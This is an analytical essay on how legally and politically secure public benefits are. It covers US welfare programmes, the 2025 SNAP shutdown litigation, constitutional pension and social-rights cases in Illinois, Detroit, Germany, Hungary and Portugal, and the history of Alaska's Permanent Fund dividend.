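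The new funding rules help explain the drop. Suppose a family received $6,000 a year and the federal government paid half. Under AFDC, a state that removed the family saved $3,000. Under TANF, it can spend the whole $6,000 on something else that the grant allows, such as child care or tax credits. Cash payments fell from 71% of federal and state TANF spending in 1997 to 21.8% in 2024, according to CLASP (2026), an anti-poverty organisation. States also gained the power to impose stricter work rules and time limits.

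Even before 1996, when eligible families had a legal right to AFDC, that right did not protect the value of the payments. Benefits were not automatically adjusted for inflation, and many states let them lose value by not raising them enough. The political scientist Paul Pierson noted that real benefits fell further under President Carter, when inflation was high, than under President Reagan, who wanted to cut them.

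TANF also expires unless Congress extends it. Congress has done so repeatedly, and the latest extension funds the program only until 31 December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant*.

### Food aid in the 2025 shutdown

The food stamp programme, now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), is still an entitlement, but Congress must fund it through regular appropriations. The government shut down on 1 October 2025 because Congress had not passed them. The Department of Agriculture announced that it would suspend November's benefits for about 42 million people, although it had reserves. The Jerusalem Post reported that no earlier shutdown had halted the 60-year-old programme.

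Churches and charities sued in Rhode Island, and on 31 October Judge John McConnell ordered the department to use its reserves. The department prepared partial payments, then changed the formula on 5 November, which delayed them further. The next day McConnell ordered full payment and called the department's conduct "arbitrary and capricious", according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court blocks order requiring full SNAP funding* (2025). Full payment required another $4 billion, which the department would have to take from money held for child nutrition.

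On 7 November the department told states that it was working towards full payments while asking higher courts to let it pay less. That night Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson paused McConnell's order to give the appeals court time to consider it (Howe, 2025, *Supreme Court temporarily pauses ruling on November SNAP payments*). Some states had already begun to pay in full, and the department told them to "undo" this or face penalties. On 9 November the appeals court refused to suspend McConnell's order. It noted that the department had done nothing to prepare even partial payments until a judge made it act (Courthouse News). The next day a judge in Boston blocked the instruction to undo payments. On 11 November the Supreme Court extended the pause by two days, and only Jackson said she would have let the lower court orders take effect at once (WHYY, 2025, *Supreme Court extends its order blocking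 full SNAP payments*).

Congress then passed a funding law, which President Trump signed on 12 November, the shutdown's 43rd day. Full benefits resumed before the Supreme Court had decided whether the department had to use the child nutrition money.

The lawsuits helped recipients, since the department had planned to pay them nothing. But the judges could only tell officials how to use money that Congress had already provided, and without the reserves there would have been none. Social Security pensions went out as usual throughout the shutdown because they have a permanent appropriation.

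### How Social Security has lasted

Social Security has survived since 1935 partly because Congress has cut it slowly. By early 1983 its retirement fund was within months of running out. A bipartisan commission negotiated a rescue that increased revenue and reduced benefits. Congress delayed that year's inflation adjustment by six months and began to tax the benefits of better-off retirees. It also gradually raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67. The change applies in full only to people born in 1960 or later, who began turning 65 in 2025, long after most of the legislators who voted for it had left Congress. Someone born in 1960 who claimed at 65 received about 13% less than under the old rule, for example $1,733 a month instead of $2,000.

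Social Security's trustees projected in their 2025 report that the retirement fund would use up its reserves in 2033, when incoming revenue would cover 77% of scheduled benefits. A retiree due $2,000 a month would then get $1,540. This cut would not require a vote, because the law allows officials to pay pensions only from the trust funds and makes it an offence to spend more than the funds contain. Lanza and Nicola concluded that retirees would still have a legal right to the missing $460 but would have to wait until the fund had enough money or Congress changed the law. A court would be unlikely to order payment sooner.

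*The New Politics of the Welfare State* (Pierson, 1996) argues that benefits survive for political reasons. A cut imposes a definite loss on people who know they are losing, while each taxpayer's gain is small and uncertain. Voters also react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Large programmes create organised defenders, such as the American Association of Retired Persons, which had 28 million members and a staff of 1,300 by the late 1980s. Politicians who want to cut benefits therefore try to avoid blame by delaying the effects, hiding them in technical rules, compensating influential groups or sharing responsibility with the other party. The 1983 Social Security rescue used several of these methods.

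For Pierson, Britain under Margaret Thatcher was a good test of whether politics could protect benefits without legal barriers. British courts could not strike down an Act of Parliament, and one party hostile to much of the welfare state held power throughout the 1980s. Yet between 1979 and 1990, spending on income transfers, housing, education and health together fell only from 26.1% to 25.6% of trend national income. The government did make real cuts where the losses were hard to see or where it could offer something in return. It adopted a less generous formula for raising the basic pension each year and cut housing subsidies after selling about 1.5 million public homes to their tenants.

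Payroll contributions give retirees a further political advantage. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted them because they would give workers "a legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions. *Flemming* showed that he was wrong about the legal right. But according to the history of the case, newspapers barely covered the ruling, and many Americans still believe they own their benefits. People who believe this tend to see a cut as theft.

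### Where the political explanation falls short

In an article published in January 1996, Pierson doubted that the public would have much tolerance for sharp cuts by Republicans in Congress. Seven months later, a Democratic president signed the law abolishing AFDC. Pierson's argument still helps explain why AFDC was vulnerable. He had observed that programmes restricted to the poor had far less support, and that federal politicians could cut AFDC more easily because they shared responsibility for it with the states. But his general forecast was too optimistic, and a programme's size alone does not protect it.

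Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, covered about 70 million people in 2025, roughly as many as Social Security, including many nursing-home residents with middle-class families. In July 2025 Congress nevertheless passed a law that the Congressional Budget Office expected to reduce federal Medicaid spending by about $900 billion over ten years. Among other changes, the law would require many adults without disabilities to show 80 hours a month of work or similar activity. Republicans passed it without any Democratic votes, by 218 to 214 in the House and by the vice-president's casting vote in the Senate.

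The Medicaid law used the methods Pierson described. It set January 2027 as the general deadline for the work rule, just after the 2026 congressional elections, and left the states to enforce it. Its supporters could say they were removing people who refused to work, and recipients who lost coverage over paperwork might blame a state office. But Pierson expected these methods to produce modest cuts, and thought Republicans would not risk large ones without Democratic support. The Medicaid law suggests that a determined majority will accept the risk when it can present the people who lose benefits as undeserving.

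Senate rules also make Social Security pensions harder to cut than cash welfare or Medicaid. Congress passed both the 1996 welfare law and the 2025 Medicaid cuts through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Reconciliation bills may not change Social Security pensions, so a bill to cut them normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. This is a legal advantage, although no retiree could enforce it in court and Congress could change it.

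When Congress does nothing, existing law determines much of what happens to benefits. Under present rules, TANF's grant loses value every year, and SNAP stops when its funding runs out. Social Security benefits rise with prices until the program's reserves are gone, then fall by almost a quarter. Whether Congress steps in, and whom it protects, depends more on politics. A benefit meant to last for decades would be better protected by permanent funding and automatic increases than by a declaration that it is a right, but it would still need a majority willing to keep those rules.

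Automation could weaken that political support even if it made almost everyone a recipient. Workers who no longer earned wages could not say that they had paid for their pensions through a payroll tax. And if taxes on a few owners of capital financed payments to the whole population, those owners would become the small group with the most to gain from organising. Recipients would have far more votes, and each would notice a cut, but they would no longer be the only side with the advantage that Pierson saw in concentrated interests.

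## Benefits guaranteed by a constitution

Drafters put a benefit into a constitution so that its recipients do not have to win every budget vote to keep it. A general social right promises everyone a benefit such as social security or a decent minimum, but usually leaves the amount to the legislature. A no-cuts clause forbids the legislature to reduce a named benefit, most often public employees' pensions. Some courts have also read property clauses to cover benefits, even when the clauses do not mention them. These guarantees matter most when the government runs short of money, and each kind has been in force during at least one serious fiscal crisis.

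### Illinois: a pension the state could not cut

The Illinois constitution of 1970 makes membership of a public pension scheme a contract whose benefits "shall not be diminished or impaired". The state had set aside only 41.8% of what it owed its pensioners, and the delegates who proposed the clause hoped it would force the legislature to put in the rest. But by June 2013 the state had still set aside only 41.1%, according to the Illinois Supreme Court's *In re Pension Reform Litigation* (2015), and the shortfall in its five schemes was approaching $100 billion.

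In December 2013 the legislature passed a law to reduce that shortfall by $21.4 billion. It made employees under 46 wait up to five years longer for their pensions, capped the salary that counted towards them, and replaced a guaranteed 3% annual increase with a smaller one. With the 3% increase, a pension of $30,000 a year grows to about $54,000 a year after twenty years. The law did not change judges' pensions.

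The court struck down the whole law unanimously. It held that the clause protects employees from their first day at work, so the state may not worsen the terms even for pensions they have yet to earn. The state argued that a fiscal emergency allowed it to override the clause, as emergencies sometimes allow governments to alter ordinary contracts. The judges replied that the drafters had rejected wording that would have permitted "reasonable modifications". They also thought the legislature had largely caused the crisis by underfunding pensions for decades and letting a temporary income tax rise lapse during the case. They added that if an emergency could justify cancelling pensions, it could also justify cancelling the state's bonds or seizing private capital. In *Pension Protection in the Illinois Supreme Court*, the bankruptcy scholar Skeel (2015) found the ruling surprisingly broad, because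 it suggested that the state could never reduce these pensions, however bad its finances.

In 2016 the court also rejected a plan for two Chicago pension funds, a ruling that Madiar (2016) discusses in *Illinois Public Pensions*. The plan paired lower benefits with money to keep the funds solvent, and the city argued that employees would gain overall. The court answered that employees already had a right to full payment, whether or not the funds had the money. Chicago raised property taxes and introduced a tax on water and sewer use to pay for pensions, and in 2017 the state raised its income tax rate from 3.75% to 4.95%.

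The clause protected the pensioners at the expense of taxpayers and younger colleagues. Employees who joined after 2010 get a lower pension, which the clause allows because nobody had promised them the old one. But a court can order a state to pay pensions more easily than it can make the legislature set money aside for them, and the state's shortfall had passed $140 billion by 2024.

Such a clause need not be permanent. Arizona's constitution has almost the same wording, and courts there also blocked cuts. Because the clause gave recipients a veto, the state negotiated smaller annual increases with police and firefighters' unions in 2016, and voters approved the constitutional amendment this required.

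### Detroit: why federal bankruptcy law prevailed

Michigan's 1963 constitution protects accrued public pensions in nearly the same words as Illinois's. In July 2013 Detroit filed for bankruptcy with about $18 billion in debts and more than 100,000 creditors. The city estimated the shortfall in its two pension funds at $3.5 billion. The funds' actuary, who assumed that investments would earn about 8% a year, estimated it at under $1 billion. Retired general employees received pensions averaging about $18,000 a year, and retired police and firefighters about $30,000, generally without Social Security.

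In the U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *Opinion Regarding Eligibility* (2013), Judge Steven Rhodes ruled that bankruptcy could reduce these pensions. Michigan could not have cut them itself, because its own constitution forbade it and the federal constitution forbids states to impair contracts. But the federal constitution does not forbid Congress to do so and gives it the power to make bankruptcy laws, which override state law. "Impairing contracts is what the bankruptcy process does," Rhodes wrote. The federal government had not imposed this on Michigan, since a city can file for bankruptcy only with its state's permission, and the governor had given it.

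The pension funds replied that a pension was more than a contract, because the clause forbade the state to "diminish" pensions as well as impair them. Rhodes thought the extra word added nothing. The clause itself called pensions a "contractual obligation", and in bankruptcy an unsecured contract creditor gets a share of whatever there is. He said the drafters could instead have barred cities from bankruptcy, made pensions a form of property, given pensioners security over the city's assets, or required the state to guarantee payment.

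The final plan cut pensions much less than this ruling suggested. General retirees lost 4.5% of their pensions and all future cost-of-living increases, as Rhodes (2014) explained in *Oral Opinion on the Record*. Police and firefighters kept their full basic pensions but lost 45% of the increases. Some general retirees also had to return interest that their fund had wrongly credited to their savings accounts, though a cap limited the combined loss to 20% of the annual pension. The 4.5% figure understates what general retirees lost because it leaves out the cost-of-living increases. An $18,000 pension falls to $17,190 after the cut, and after twenty years of 3% inflation, that amount will buy what about $9,500 buys today.

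The money came from the "Grand Bargain", in which the state, charitable foundations and the Detroit Institute of Arts promised $816 million over twenty years, on condition that the city's art collection was protected from creditors. The plan won 73% of the vote among retired general employees and 82% among retired police and firefighters. In return for the money, retirees dropped their appeal, which Rhodes gave about a 25% chance of success, and their claim that the state owed them the shortfall. The plan erased about $7 billion of debt, according to Insurance Journal's *Detroit Bankruptcy Exit Plan Cleared by Judge* (2014).

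The clause probably still helped. Retirees recovered only about a tenth of the value of their health insurance, which the clause did not cover. Rhodes later cited the clause as one reason the plan could treat pensioners better than financial creditors. But the city was also lucky to have an art collection that donors wanted to save, and few insolvent governments have one.

Illinois pensioners do not face the same danger from their state, because American states cannot file for bankruptcy. A new guarantee in a state or provincial constitution would protect benefits only as far as national law allows, and only if the government that owes them has the power to tax whoever has the money.

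### Germany: a right to a calculation

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, contains no list of social rights, but the Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to basic support from the articles on human dignity and the social state. Under the court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010* (2010), everyone in need has a right to what they require for physical existence and for a minimum of social, cultural and political life.

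The case concerned Hartz IV, a benefit that from 2005 paid a single adult €345 a month plus housing and heating. Officials set the rate by taking what the poorest fifth of single-person households spent, excluding those on social assistance, and subtracting items they thought unnecessary. They made deductions for furs and gliders without checking whether poor households bought any, and left out education without giving a reason. A child under 14 got 60% of the adult rate, though nobody had studied what children need.

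In *Standard benefits paid according to the Second Book of the Code of Social Law* (2010), the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down the calculation behind the €345 benefit but did not find the amount "evidently insufficient". The court explained that judges cannot derive a figure from the constitution, so they ask only whether a benefit is evidently insufficient and whether the legislature used sound data and consistent reasoning. It gave parliament until the end of the year to recalculate and kept the old rules in force meanwhile.

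Parliament finished two months late. It added school and activity benefits for children, but raised the adult rate, by then €359, by only €5. It had removed alcohol and tobacco from the calculation and compared recipients with the poorest 15% of single households instead of 20%. The court accepted the new rates in 2014. On this evidence, a right to a reasoned calculation does little to raise a benefit if the government can choose the assumptions.

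A constitutional right to subsistence protects more against outright neglect. In 2012 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that payments to asylum seekers were evidently insufficient, because parliament had left them unchanged since 1993 while prices rose by more than 30%. It ordered an immediate increase of roughly half. In 2019 it limited the cuts that officials could impose on jobseekers who broke the rules, generally to 30% of the standard benefit. A subsistence right can thus stop inflation from eroding a payment, whereas the legal protections of most American programmes do not.

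The German method of measuring need would be hard to apply under full automation. It relies on what poor households without social assistance spend, and if nearly everyone lived on public payments, there would be few if any such households to observe. The right itself could adapt better, because the court ties the minimum to the society's stage of development and living conditions. But it would still guarantee only a minimum, not a fixed share of the wealth that machines produced.

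### Hungary and Portugal: cuts that were too sudden or too unequal

In 1995 Hungary feared it would default on its foreign debt, and the finance minister, Lajos Bokros, cut family, maternity and sickness benefits as part of an austerity package. The constitution gave citizens a "right to social security", but the Constitutional Court relied mainly on legal certainty and on the protection of benefits that people had paid for. According to the Dullah Omar Institute's *Magyar Közlöny Hungarian Constitutional Court (Official Gazette) 56/1995*, the court objected that parliament had published some changes on 15 June for a start on 1 July, which gave families two weeks to adjust. The court annulled the start date without deciding whether the cuts themselves were too large.

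The Hungarian Constitutional Court went further in September, when *Decision 56/1995 (IX.15.) AB* (1995) struck down the central provisions of new sick pay rules. As the Global Health and Human Rights Database summarises them, the rules left workers without pay for the first 5 of 25 days of illness a year and gave them 75% of basic salary for the other 20. Because workers had to belong to the insurance scheme and pay into it, the state could not simply withdraw the cover.

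The Hungarian government delayed and rewrote its changes. A means test for family allowances took effect in April 1996, and a later government abolished it in 1999. Scheppele (2004), in *A Realpolitik Defense of Social Rights*, reports that Hungary also used the rulings to get better terms from the International Monetary Fund, which found it hard to demand that a government disobey its own highest court. Russia's court made a similar decision, but the Russian government ignored it.

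The legal scholar András Sajó thought the Hungarian judges had acted irresponsibly. He wrote in *Socialist welfare schemes and constitutional adjudication in Hungary* that they refused even to consider the government's argument that the debt threatened bankruptcy. Hungary avoided default despite the rulings, but this does not settle whether Sajó was right, because a devaluation, a tax on imports and inflation did much to prevent it. Inflation reached 28% that year and reduced the real value of every benefit that the state did not raise, without any law for the court to annul.

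Portugal's constitution has one of Europe's longest lists of social rights, but here too the judges relied mostly on another principle, in this case equality. Under the terms of a €78 billion rescue loan agreed in 2011, the government suspended the two extra monthly payments that public employees and pensioners received each year. Someone with a pension of €1,500, normally paid fourteen times a year, would lose €3,000 out of €21,000. In July 2012 the Constitutional Court ruled that the suspension violated equality because it placed a burden on public employees and pensioners that others did not bear. But the court let the cuts stand for 2012, since the year was half over and the lenders had set a deficit target.

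The government restored one payment and announced a large rise in income tax. In April 2013 the court struck down the suspension of the other payment, along with levies on sickness and unemployment benefits, which cost the budget about €1.3 billion. In December it rejected a 10% cut to many public employees' pensions, this time because pensioners had reasonably relied on the old rules. The government responded by extending a temporary pension levy, which the court had already approved, to smaller pensions. In May 2014 the court struck down a new set of public pay cuts. The government went back to an older, milder set, which the court allowed only until the end of 2015.

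Over those two years Portuguese recipients kept a good deal of money, and the court's repeated refusals made several permanent cuts temporary. The government still needed savings, and part of the burden moved to taxpayers, including many of the same recipients.

This reasoning would protect recipients of a universal income less. The Portuguese court objected that the state had singled out one group, and the Hungarian court objected to haste. A government that announced a 20% cut to everybody's payment two years in advance would avoid both objections. Judges would then have to decide whether the remaining amount was enough, and the German court gives parliament the most latitude on that question.

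### Benefits as possessions in European human rights law

The European Convention on Human Rights contains no right to social security, but its first protocol protects the "peaceful enjoyment of possessions". In *Stec and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg held that a welfare benefit, contributory or not, counts as a possession if national law grants it as of right to people who meet the conditions. As in *Roth*, national law creates the claim, but the Strasbourg court, unlike American courts, can then ask whether a change in the law was itself proportionate.

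The court asks whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it served a public interest, and whether it struck a fair balance or placed an excessive burden on the individual. In *Béláné Nagy v. Hungary* (2016), a woman had received a disability pension from 2001 until 2010, when officials reassessed her under a new method and stopped it. A new law that took effect in 2012 made her eligible again on medical grounds, but it required 1,095 days of insurance cover in the previous five years, and she had only 947. The court found a violation by nine votes to eight, because she had paid contributions for many years and the change had left her with no disability benefit. It awarded her €15,000. The eight dissenters thought she could not possess a benefit whose legal conditions she did not meet. The narrow vote makes the ruling a weak basis for later claims.

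The court has treated general cuts in a crisis differently. In *Koufaki and ADEDY v. Greece* (2013), it dismissed two complaints about the first Greek austerity laws without holding a full hearing. Ioanna Koufaki, a lawyer in the public service, had lost 23% of her monthly pay, which fell from €2,436 to €1,886. ADEDY, the public servants' union confederation, also complained about pensions, because the state had replaced the extra monthly payments with smaller sums. The court accepted that Greece faced an exceptional crisis, left the choice of savings to the Greek parliament, and noted that the cut did not threaten Koufaki's subsistence.

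Later in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a complaint by two Portuguese pensioners about the suspended payments of 2012, the same cuts that Portugal's own judges had found unconstitutional. European property protection therefore works much better for a person who loses an entire benefit through a change of rules than for millions who each lose a fifth. This is arguably defensible, since judges in Strasbourg can know only so much about a national budget, but it leaves the protection weakest against the kind of cut a government would make to a universal payment.

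### When a government controls the constitution

Hungary's Constitutional Court held in 1995 that no economic emergency could suspend constitutional guarantees, but the government elected in 2010 changed those guarantees. The Fidesz coalition won 53% of the vote and, because the electoral system favoured the largest party, more than two thirds of the seats, which was enough to amend the constitution. That October the court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance pay in the public sector. Parliament then removed much of the court's power to review laws on public finance, on 16 November according to the constitutional lawyers Chronowski and Varju.

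According to the Hungarian Constitutional Court's *Questionnaire* (2014), while public debt exceeds half of national income, the court may review budget and tax laws only for violations of a few rights. These include life, dignity and freedom of religion, but not property or equality. Hungary's debt has exceeded that level since the restriction began. The court's president called it unacceptable to exempt a whole field of law from the constitution.

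The new constitution of 2012, which Fidesz adopted while the opposition boycotted the process, also replaced citizens' "right to social security" with a statement that Hungary "shall strive to provide" it. This change removed less than it seems, because judges had already read the old right as a duty on the state to provide a minimum, not as a claim to particular sums. A new provision lets the law adjust support according to the "usefulness to the community" of what the recipient does. In an economy with little paid work, a government could use that provision against nearly anyone. Over the same period, the government took over most private pension savings, and the constitutional court did not prevent it.

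The European Court of Human Rights helped somewhat. In *N.K.M. v. Hungary* (2013), it found that the 98% tax had violated a dismissed civil servant's right to her possessions, but the judgment came three years after the tax and dealt only with her payment.

A government can raise benefits while their constitutional protection weakens. In *Vanishing Rights*, Ploszka (2025) compares Hungary with Poland, where the Law and Justice government introduced generous social transfers, including 500 złoty a month per child. He argues that social rights lost constitutional protection in both countries as their constitutional courts lost independence. Polish families received more money but had less assurance that a later government would keep paying it. Péter Magyar's election victory has since reopened the question in Hungary. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities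 for Hungary*, Scheppele puts reform of the Constitutional Court first and discusses how to undo the previous government's constitutional changes without copying its methods.

The difficulty of amendment therefore matters as much as the text. In Hungary, two thirds of a single chamber could amend the constitution, which was a weak barrier because one party could win that many seats with about half the votes. The American requirement that three quarters of the states ratify an amendment is a far stronger one. Germany forbids any amendment that touches human dignity or the basic principle of the social state, so a majority of any size would have to replace the constitution to abolish the subsistence right legally. Drafters can safely make a vague principle permanent, but a precise sum that nobody can amend may become unaffordable or trivial within a generation.

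### What the averages show

Courtroom victories are a biased sample of what constitutional rights achieve, because they come from countries where people can sue and governments obey the rulings. *Rights Without Resources* (2017), by Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, estimated the average effect of constitutional rights to education and health care on public spending in each area. It compared spending before and after countries around the world adopted these rights with spending in countries that lacked them, adjusting for differences such as wealth and democracy. It found no increase that was statistically significant or large enough to matter.

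Their earlier work on six political rights, *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), found that countries tended to respect the rights to form unions and political parties better after adopting them, but not rights that people exercise alone, such as free expression. Chilton and Versteeg argue that this is because unions and parties have members, money and a motive to defend the right they need to exist. A single citizen who loses a benefit has little reason to spend years in court for everybody else.

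This fits the pension cases well. Retirees' associations and unions brought the Illinois suits and negotiated in Detroit. Elsewhere, public employees were among the main litigants and lobbyists. Recipients of a universal payment would have no such organisation unless someone created one. A guarantee might therefore be more durable if it also funded a body with standing to sue on their behalf.

The spending study has limits as a test of durability. Countries do not adopt rights at random, and a country might add a right to health because it expects to spend more or less for other reasons. Counting constitutional texts also groups rights that courts enforce with declarations they ignore. Total spending can stay level while a right changes who receives it. Hiroaki Matsuura's study of 157 countries from 1970 to 2007 found that infant and child mortality fell after countries adopted a right to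 health, especially in democracies, but it has the same selection problem. Most importantly, education and health budgets in ordinary years are little evidence of whether a right prevents cuts to cash benefits in a bad year. A right could prevent cuts without raising spending, as in Illinois, where the clause left pension funding almost unchanged but stopped a $21.4 billion reduction.

A guarantee also ends with its constitution unless the next one repeats it. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, 2009) estimates how long national constitutions written since 1789 last. About 7% end within two years, half end by age 18, and 19% reach 50. At those rates, a twenty-year-old who will need an income until eighty would probably live under several constitutions.

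The average lifespan of constitutions can understate or overstate how long a guaranteed benefit will last. Constitutions have lasted 32 years on average in Western Europe, against about 10 in Africa, and a new constitution often copies its predecessor's rights. But a constitution can survive after an amendment removes the guarantee or judges stop enforcing it, as in Hungary.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton also found that constitutions last longer when they are reasonably easy to amend, because people can adapt them instead of starting again. This complicates the case for entrenchment, because if a clause fixes a payment too rigidly, a future majority may find it easier to replace the constitution. Drafters who want to put Alaska's dividend into the state constitution must likewise choose between writing in a formula that could become unaffordable and leaving the amount to the legislators they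 want to restrain.

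## The Alaska Permanent Fund dividend

Alaska's constitution protects the savings in the Permanent Fund, the state's sovereign wealth fund, but not the dividend that nearly every resident receives from the fund's earnings. From 1983 to 2015, the state paid the amount set by a formula in state law. It has paid less every year since, although the formula is still law.

### How the fund and the formula work

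Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to create the fund in 1976, when the state was about to become rich from oil. The amendment requires the state to deposit in the fund at least a quarter of its mineral royalties, lease rentals and similar receipts, but does not require it to deposit oil taxes. The state may use this money, known as the principal, only for investments that produce income, so spending it would require another amendment. Governor Jay Hammond, who proposed the fund, wanted to save part of the oil wealth for later generations and to curb wasteful government spending.

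The earnings have much weaker protection. They go into an account called the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority vote, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. The corporation manages the fund for the state. At the end of June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, or about $124,000 per resident. Of this, $73.8 billion was in the principal, including unrealised gains, and $18.1 billion was in the earnings reserve (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, 2026).

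The dividend formula has three steps, set out in the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017).

- The corporation adds up the fund's net income for the last five fiscal years and takes 21% of the total, which is slightly more than one average year's income.
- It transfers half of the result to a dividend account.
- The Department of Revenue deducts administrative and other costs and divides the rest by the number of eligible residents.

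For 2016 the five-year total was about $13.1 billion. Keithley, who runs a group that campaigns for full dividends, calculates in *Brad Keithley's Chart of the Week* that 21% of this was $2.758 billion, and half of that was $1.379 billion. After deductions, each of about 638,000 recipients would have received $2,052.

The formula gave residents a share of the fund's profits rather than a guaranteed sum, so the dividend fell to $878 in 2012, when the five-year average still included the financial crisis, and reached $2,072 in 2015.

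In 2018 the legislature added another rule, which allowed it to withdraw up to 5.25% of the fund's average value each year, falling to 5% from mid-2021, and to spend the money on public services as well as dividends. The average covers the first five of the last six fiscal years, so one good or bad year doesn't change the withdrawal much. For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, an average value of about $80 billion allowed a withdrawal of $4.0 billion.

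The 2018 law did not settle how to divide that money, and it left the old formula in place. In 2026, dividends under that formula would have totaled $2.37 billion, or 59% of the withdrawal. The cap is also an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can exceed it.

### From rewards for long residence to equal payments

The first dividend law, passed in 1980, entitled each adult to $50 for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state. Someone who had lived there throughout would get $1,050, while someone who had arrived the year before would get $50. Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued.

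The US Supreme Court struck down the scheme, 8–1, in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). Alaska argued that the payments would encourage people to stay and give them an interest in how the state managed the fund. Chief Justice Warren Burger replied that neither aim explained why the state should pay people for years they had lived there before the law existed. Alaska also wanted to reward residents for past contributions, but Burger held that this was not a legitimate purpose under the constitution's guarantee of equal protection. If it were, a state could also ration its services or set its taxes by length of residence.

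The ruling limits how much a public dividend can resemble property. Alaska could not give its early residents a larger claim than newcomers, whereas a company's founders can keep a larger stake than later investors. The state may still require a year's residence, after which every new resident receives an equal share. A resident who moves away for good loses the dividend.

The legislature switched to equal payments, and the first cheques, for $1,000 each, went out in 1982. That amount was an arbitrary round number, according to Commonwealth North's *Permanent fund has been permanent for 50 years* (2026). The formula set the next year's dividend at $386.

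Legislators wanted the dividend to build public support for managing the fund conservatively, as the economists Matthew Berman and Random Reamey explain in a 2016 study attached to state representative Rauscher's *Hearing Request for House Bills 65 and 66* (2017). People who received a cheque every autumn would have a reason to object if politicians raided the fund.

Voters showed that support in 1999. Oil had fallen to around $10 a barrel and the state was running a deficit. That September, the state asked voters whether it should use part of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. About 83% said no. The vote was only advisory, but politicians left the earnings alone, and oil prices soon recovered.

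### The veto and the lawsuit

Oil prices collapsed again between 2014 and early 2016, and the state again faced a large deficit. The legislature appropriated the full amount the formula required, which it estimated at $1.362 billion. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut this to $695.65 million with his line-item veto, the power to strike or reduce single items in a budget. Overriding the veto would have required the votes of three quarters of all legislators, and the legislature did not hold a vote. Each recipient got $1,022.

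As Rauscher pointed out, the vetoed money stayed in the earnings reserve and did not fund any public services. He introduced bills to pay every recipient the missing $1,030 or so, but none became law.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The statute said that the corporation "shall" transfer the money to the dividend account, and they argued that this made the transfer automatic, leaving nothing for a governor to veto. They had to overcome a clause in the state constitution that forbids "dedicating" revenue, meaning reserving it in advance for a particular purpose. The drafters had considered dedicated revenue "a fiscal evil" because it stops the legislature and governor from weighing each programme against the others every year.

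The 1976 amendment had added an exception to this clause with the words "as provided in section 15", which refer to the section that establishes the fund. Section 15 says that the fund's income shall go into the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law". Wielechowski read the two phrases together to mean that the legislature could dedicate the income to dividends by passing a law, and he considered the dividend statute such a law.

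The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this reading in August 2017. It took "provided" to mean "supplied", and section 15 itself supplies only one dedication, the deposit of mineral revenue into the fund. The phrase about income lets the legislature keep the earnings outside the general fund until it decides how to use them, but does not let one legislature commit them on behalf of later ones. The judges added that such a large exception would have defeated the rule against dedicated revenue, and that nobody had explained it to voters in 1976. Dividends therefore need an appropriation every year, which the governor may veto, and must compete for money "just as other state programs" do.

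The decision is open to criticism. McGee (2020), in *Did the Alaska Supreme Court Get it Right in its Decision*, argues that voters would not ordinarily have understood "provided" to mean "supplied". McGee had represented three residents who supported Wielechowski in the case, and so was not neutral. But in 1980 the state's attorney general also thought that the legislature could probably make dividends automatic, and in 1994 the court itself described the transfers as automatic.

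The state might not have had to pay the full dividend even if the Alaska Supreme Court had read "provided" differently. The trial judge had ruled against Wielechowski without deciding whether the dedication was valid, because money can't leave the state treasury without an appropriation. The state's lawyers had doubted for decades that the payments could be automatic, and the legislature had made an appropriation every year since 1982, apparently as a precaution. In 2006 the Supreme Court had upheld a governor's veto of cash bonuses for older Alaskans, although a statute required the state to pay them.

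### Payments since 2016

The veto was supposed to be an emergency measure, but no later legislature has returned to the formula. Under the formula, the 2017 dividend would have been more than $2,300, according to Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017), but the state paid $1,100. In the table, the formula amounts for later years are a 2024 projection by Keithley, a 2025 estimate from Fortune (2025) and a 2026 estimate from *The Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* by the Legislative Finance Division, the legislature's nonpartisan budget office.

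| Year | Formula | Paid | Share of formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2,052 | $1,022 | 50% |
| 2017 | over $2,300 | $1,100 | under 48% |
| 2024 | $3,644 | $1,702 | 47% |
| 2025 | about $3,800 | $1,000 | 26% |
| 2026 | about $3,700 | $1,200 | 32% |

The payments for 2024 and 2026 include "energy relief" of $298 and $200, which the legislature added when the state had extra money. Residents received $1,600 in 2018, $1,606 in 2019, $992 in 2020, $1,114 in 2021, $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. Keithley calculates that the cut was larger than the payment in five of the eight years from 2016 to 2023, and that the average cut also exceeded the average payment.

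*Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (Sabbatini, 2026) reports that the 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the lowest ever after inflation. The 2026 dividend was also $1,000, so without the energy relief, that year's payment would have been worth even less.

The proposed 2026 dividend changed repeatedly during the budget process. Governor Mike Dunleavy's first draft budget, in December 2025, included about $3,800 per person and would have taken more than $1.8 billion from savings, according to the Juneau Empire. Officials later lowered the estimate of a full dividend to about $3,700. In the spring, a state House committee voted 6–5 for a full dividend, with more than half of the money to come from the Constitutional Budget Reserve, the state's main savings account. Spending from that account requires a three-quarters vote in both chambers, and legislative leaders told the Juneau Independent that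 the proposal would not get enough votes.

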